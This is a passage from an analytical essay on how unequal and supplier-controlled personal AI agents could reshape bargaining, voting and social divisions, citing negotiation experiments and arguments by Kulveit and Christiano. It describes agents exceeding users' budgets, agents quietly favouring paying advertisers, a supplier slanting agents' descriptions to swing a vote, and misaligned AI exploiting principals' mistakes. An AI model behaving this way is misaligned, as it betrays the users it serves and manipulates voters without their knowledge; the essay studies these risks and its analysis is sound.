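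A ruling coalition could try to repeal such rights, so their protection depends on how hard they are to change. If repeal needs two-thirds of the vote, a pact needs 667 members instead of 501. Taking $1,000 from each of the remaining 333 residents would give each member about $499, half of what each member of the smaller coalition gets. If repeal also requires a second vote four years after the first, the town's yearly turnover of 2% will reduce a pact of 700 members to about 646 by then. To reach 667 votes, it would have to win over at least 21 people who had never signed.

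## Unequal agents and shared suppliers as new cleavages

Everyone in the scenario has so far had an equally capable agent. If a pact has to win over 21 outsiders and its agents bargain better than theirs, it can do so while giving up less. Capability stratification is a lasting ranking of people by how capable their AI agents are. It would be a new division in society, and it would reinforce the division between rich and poor if richer people buy the better agents.

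### Who gets the strong agents?

Suppose 30 of 100 people are rich. There are 30 strong agents, and the 70 people who don't get one have to use a weak agent. The strong agents could go to people at random or to those who pay the most. Or a public service could give all 100 people an agent of the same quality.

| How people get agents | Rich people with a strong agent | Others with a strong agent | Gap between the two shares | Selway's index for wealth and agent quality |
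|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 0 points | 1 |
| By purchase | 27 of 30 | 3 of 70 | 86 points | 0.14 |
| Equal provision | Same agent for all | Same agent for all | None | No second division to measure |

Random assignment divides people by agent quality in a way that cuts across wealth. The 21 rich people with weak agents share an interest with the 49 others who have weak agents, for example in a law against tricking such agents. If people buy their agents instead, only three rich people share that interest. But random assignment wouldn't last if people could sell their agents, because the 21 rich people could buy strong agents from the 21 others who have them.

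However people get their agents, the 70 can still outvote the 30, which is Madison's remedy for minority factions, but only if they stay together. Suppose a tax takes $700 a year from each rich person and pays $300 to each of the others. The rich need 21 more votes to repeal it. Each of the 21 would want more than $300 to switch, and the rich could afford to pay them up to $1,000 each. They might settle on $650 if their agents were evenly matched, but on only $350 if the rich had much stronger agents. The other 49 could disrupt the $350 deal by together paying one of the 21 about $51 to stay, which would restart the bidding, but their weak agents might not spot the opportunity in time.

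### What a weak agent costs

Experiments with unequal agents have so far dealt with prices, not votes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

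Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing of models. In the baseline, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with a copy of itself. They then replaced one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | When it buys | When it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pays about 2% more | Receives 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pays about 2% more | Receives 7.6% less |
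| Qwen2.5-14B | Pays about 1% more | Receives 6.9% less |

Weak agents also disobeyed their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. People with little money who use weak agents would therefore face the greatest risk of spending money they don't have. However, GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so these gaps may be larger than those between agents people would choose.

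Anthropic's office market involved real people and belongings. In two of its four parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

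Weak buyers therefore lost about 12% of the average price in the office, but only 1–2% in the simulations, possibly because both agents knew the retail price of the simulated products, while a colleague's broken bike has no published price. Support in a vote has no published price either, so political bargaining may be closer to the office market. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and goods.

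The evidence that employees with weaker agents didn't notice comes from a survey. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. That split could easily be chance, but a real preference could also go undetected in a group this small. The evidence that people lost money is therefore stronger than the evidence that they couldn't tell. Still, people can't easily notice a loss of two or three dollars unless they know what a better agent would have obtained, and voters would rarely know that about a political deal.

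People with equal models might still get unequal results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents that bargained as buyers and sellers, and compared the results with bargaining between humans. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained, and depended on who had written the instructions. The researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue what one wants "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). Anthropic found, by contrast, that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once it accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Both findings can hold if results depend on how clearly people explain what they want, but not on how tough they tell the agent to be.

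A specialized program can bargain better than a leading language model. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and customized Bayesian agents, programs that update probabilities as they learn, in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, although the other players often refused them. Language models made generous offers that other language models usually accepted. A rich person might therefore gain an advantage by adding a specialized bargaining program to an ordinary agent, and a public service that provided only the language model would not remove that advantage.

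### Will falling prices close the gap?

Krier expects agents to become less unequal as they get cheaper. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that a task costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing tomorrow. The comparison with phones works for some tasks, but not for those where agents compete with each other, which phones don't usually do.

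Suppose each attempt an agent makes at a task has an independent 10% chance of finding a good solution, and a richer person can afford 20 times as many attempts as a poorer one.

| Price of an attempt | Attempts they can afford | Poorer person finds a good solution | Richer person finds a good solution | Richer person's best attempt is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 1 and 20 | 10% | 88% | 95% |
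| A tenth of it | 10 and 200 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| A hundredth of it | 100 and 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Falling prices almost eliminate the gap when the task is to fill in a benefit claim correctly, but they don't help when it is to make a better legal argument than an opponent, because the richer person still makes 20 of every 21 attempts. The political uses of agents include both kinds of task. Finding out what a new law would cost the agent's principal is like filling in the claim, while outbidding another coalition for the last few votes is a contest, like the legal argument.

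Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three sources of inequality: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They note that extra agents add less when the agents are very similar, because their work overlaps. Twenty times as many attempts may therefore be worth much less than the table implies.

Sharp and colleagues describe several trends that favour wide access. The price of running a model has been falling, companies offer cheap basic agents to attract users, and ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries. But more capable models usually cost more for the same amount of text, and difficult tasks need more text. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They say these disparities remain largely unmeasured, and want researchers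 to record how many agents people use at each income level and how much worse free agents perform than paid ones.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company cannot reserve it for paying customers. Running it well still takes computers and engineers, which gives richer users an advantage. A free model that trails the best one by a few months could soon handle benefit claims as well as anyone needs, but its users would still be at a disadvantage in any contest with users of the best model.

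Companies and governments may also restrict the strongest systems to approved users, in which case lower prices won't help anyone else. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might sell foreign buyers versions that plan less well or act less independently. Agents also need access to databases, payment systems and other software, so the companies that control these can limit what even an excellent model accomplishes. If approval goes mainly to large organizations, the resulting division will be more between organizations and individuals than between rich and poor people.

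### Vouchers, allowances and public agents

Besides relying on falling prices, Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Vouchers could work like Sweden's, which let families choose a school at public expense. He would make them generous for democratic decisions, health care and education, but wouldn't subsidize disputes over garage parking. He also proposes giving everyone an equal allowance of computing power to spend as they like, so that no official would have to decide which uses are essential.

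One reader of Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute carries, argued that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules, so a world with contracts for everything might still favour the rich. The same reader warned that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do. Another called the world Krier describes a dream for people who are good with technology and a nightmare for others.

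The first reader's objection is strongest where agents compete. If everyone receives $100 of computing power and a rich person adds $1,900, the rich person has 20 times as much as someone who adds nothing, as in the table. An equal contest would require a limit on what people may add, or a rule that both sides use the same agent. Such a rule might work for a public negotiation about a new school, but would be very hard to enforce in private deals between voters.

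Sharp and colleagues discuss a less demanding standard, universal basic agency, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to make a real difference, even if others had better ones. The standard treats access to an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever they want from life. It would protect people from missing a benefit they are owed, but they could still lose a bidding war to someone with a better agent.

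*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. This could protect people in markets, where a buyer can usually find another seller, but residents voting on a tax can't choose their opponents. Matching could even deepen the division between people with strong agents and people with weak ones, because the two groups would then rarely do business or form alliances with each other.

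### States and firms have agents too

Even if all personal agents were equal, individuals would still face organizations. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit argues that giving everyone a loyal agent would help somewhat but would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over the roles that made institutions depend on them.

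As an illustration, Kulveit divides today's power to pursue goals into 60% for individual people, 20% for corporations and 20% for states. Individuals' share would grow if only they got AI agents, but he sees no reason to expect that, since the organizations that build or regulate AI will surely use it too. If everyone gets agents, organizations can spend much more than individuals on computing power.

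He considers the objection that big companies already hire better lawyers, and replies that those lawyers are still human, which limits the advantage they give a company over a person who sues it. An individual with a cheap AI model would have a much smaller chance against a far more advanced one running on vast computing power. Kulveit also thinks companies would gain more than people from replacing human thinking with AI. A company's knowledge is spread among many employees, who misunderstand one another and wait for one another's decisions, and AI could remove much of this confusion and delay.

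His argument about coordination holds even if every agent is equally intelligent. A company's agents can share information and pursue a single strategy, while the agents of 10,000 customers serve 10,000 people with different aims. One reader replied that personal agents may coordinate much better than human negotiators do, if their principals share values. Perfect coordination would narrow the company's advantage, since the customers could agree within minutes to boycott it. But each customer's agent might still free-ride on the boycott, and the customers might disagree about what they want from the company, whereas the company can order its agents to cooperate.

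Kulveit concludes that people need institutions, and something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, as well as personal agents. But a state with superior agents could also stop serving its citizens, which is the problem that worried Brutus. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining. He says his own group cut its experiments on the subject to almost nothing for lack of money.

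Another of his readers had proposed a system of AI representatives and said it would avoid competition between unequal agents. A government would give each citizen an equally powerful agent that the citizen could adjust to his or her values, and the agents would debate under fixed rules in a giant parliament. Without such a system, this reader expects the rich and the reckless to win, the reckless because agents can act faster when people supervise them less. The system would also need a ban on stronger private agents, or people would use them to prepare for the debates.

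### Can people copy the winners?

People in weaker positions might keep up by copying those who are getting ahead. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, mathematicians use this idea to prove that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too. Both players would win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to gain about as much. Christiano uses "influence" to mean the kind that people can use for many purposes, such as money.

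If the same were true of people with personal agents, nobody's agent could increase its principal's share of wealth or power for long. Suppose ten people discover an investment that doubles their money. Ten others with as much money could make the same investment, and the two groups would remain equal.

Unequal skill breaks this assumption because a weak agent may not understand the strategy it has to copy. Wei Dai, a researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on the post: an agent that lets its principal correct it may have to respect the principal's mistakes, while an AI system without that restriction can plan further ahead and exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that instead of giving a narrow instruction such as "start a car company", the principal could ask an agent to make money and ensure that the principal stays in control of it.

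Dai doubted that this settles the matter. He thought Christiano sometimes meant narrow instructions, which make an agent safer, and sometimes broad ones, which make it more competitive. People who use personal agents face this choice. A tenant who approves every step stays in control but may be too late to join a coalition, while one who delegates broadly can keep up with faster rivals but may not understand the coalition she has joined.

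Even when all agents are equally skilled, a group can be unable to copy a strategy that depends on joint action. In the division game, two blocs that bind themselves to each other take everything, and the third can't copy them because it has no partner left. Majority rule creates the same problem on a larger scale, because 51 people can vote to tax the other 49, who can't tax them back. Christiano's assumption compares groups of similar size, but in a majority vote a small difference in size can decide the whole outcome.

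The difference in size also matters in markets if large fortunes earn higher returns. One of Kulveit's readers made this point, citing *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. If a large fortune grows by 8% a year and a small one by 4%, in 18 years the large one quadruples and the small one doubles. Equally good agents wouldn't close that gap if the better investments require a lot of money to begin with. Giving everyone equally good agents therefore can't replace rules about taxation or the power that money can buy.

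### Whom does the agent serve?

People with equally capable agents may still differ in how loyal their agents are. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals" such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's. A shopping agent, for example, might favour companies that pay its supplier. Stocker and Lehr expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI development, because advertisers lose their audience if agents do the browsing.

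The danger falls unevenly. Stocker and Lehr argue that people with more skill, data and money can build or adapt their own agents, while others depend on a standard product and are easier to influence. A better agent can increase the danger, because people trust it more and have more to lose if it acts against their interests.

Krier's answer is competition, since users who can easily switch suppliers will abandon a disloyal agent, and loyal ones should win customers. But users first have to notice the disloyalty, and Anthropic's participants hardly noticed a plain difference in the prices their agents obtained. Switching may also be harder than Krier expects, because an agent that has learned a user's preferences over several years is difficult to replace unless the user can take that knowledge to another supplier. Stocker and Lehr similarly argue that memory and personalization can lock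 customers in, though they add that agents could also help people switch between platforms.

A supplier can affect politics without telling its agents to lie. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 voters in a town use one supplier, and a proposal is about to fail by 515 votes to 485. The supplier updates its model, and its agents now describe the proposal a little more favourably. If this leads 30 of its users, or one in 20, to switch from opposing the proposal to supporting it, the proposal passes by 515 to 485. These 30 people needn't share a class, a religion or a neighbourhood, and none of them would know that the update had affected the result.

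It is uncertain how similarly agents built on one model would behave. Low and Duys warned that a shared model could make people's voices more alike, and the language models in Qian and Zhu's game shared a tendency to make concessions. But Imas, Lee and Misra found no sign that delegating to agents made outcomes more uniform, and the person who wrote the instructions often mattered more than shared code. Detailed instructions may therefore preserve many differences between principals. A shared model would have more influence on questions that principals haven't thought about, because the agent has little else to go on.

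### Does the supplier divide rich from poor?

Suppose 60 of the 100 people use supplier A and 40 use supplier B. The two companies could divide the market in several ways:

| Market | Rich people using A | Others using A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies serve everyone equally well | 18 of 30 | 42 of 70 | The supplier cuts across wealth |
| A is free and shows advertising, B is expensive | 3 of 30 | 57 of 70 | The supplier reinforces wealth |
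| Both sell a basic and a premium agent | 18 of 30 | 42 of 70 | The supplier cuts across wealth, but quality reinforces it |

The last row fits the pattern of cheap basic agents and costly premium ones that Sharp and colleagues describe. Rich and poor customers of A would then have a common interest in privacy, reliable service and honest advice. If A's model started to favour an advertiser, rich customers might help expose it, but only if the premium version did so too. A company could avoid this opposition by keeping its premium agents loyal to their customers and selling influence only over the basic ones.

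Even a supplier with both rich and poor users doesn't protect people the way most cross-cutting cleavages do, because it can change all its agents in an afternoon. A church or a neighbourhood usually contains people who disagree, and nobody can change all their minds at once. If a supplier serves 60% of voters and sways enough of them, it could influence one majority after another without its users agreeing to act together.

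Having several suppliers makes this less likely only if they don't all build on the same model. Ten companies could offer agents built on one developer's model, and a flaw in that model would affect the customers of all ten. Open-weight models let companies and skilled users inspect and modify what they run, although most people would still depend on someone else's version.

Public provision can reduce one division while creating a more dangerous dependence. If the government supplies the same agent to all 100 people, wealth no longer determines agent quality, but everyone relies on the government, which also makes the laws. Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could weaken competition and lock users in. Vouchers that people can spend with competing suppliers would reduce this risk, though the suppliers would have to meet a minimum standard of quality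 and loyalty. Somebody would have to test the agents regularly by giving them identical tasks and comparing the results, because users might never find out that their agents were getting them worse deals.
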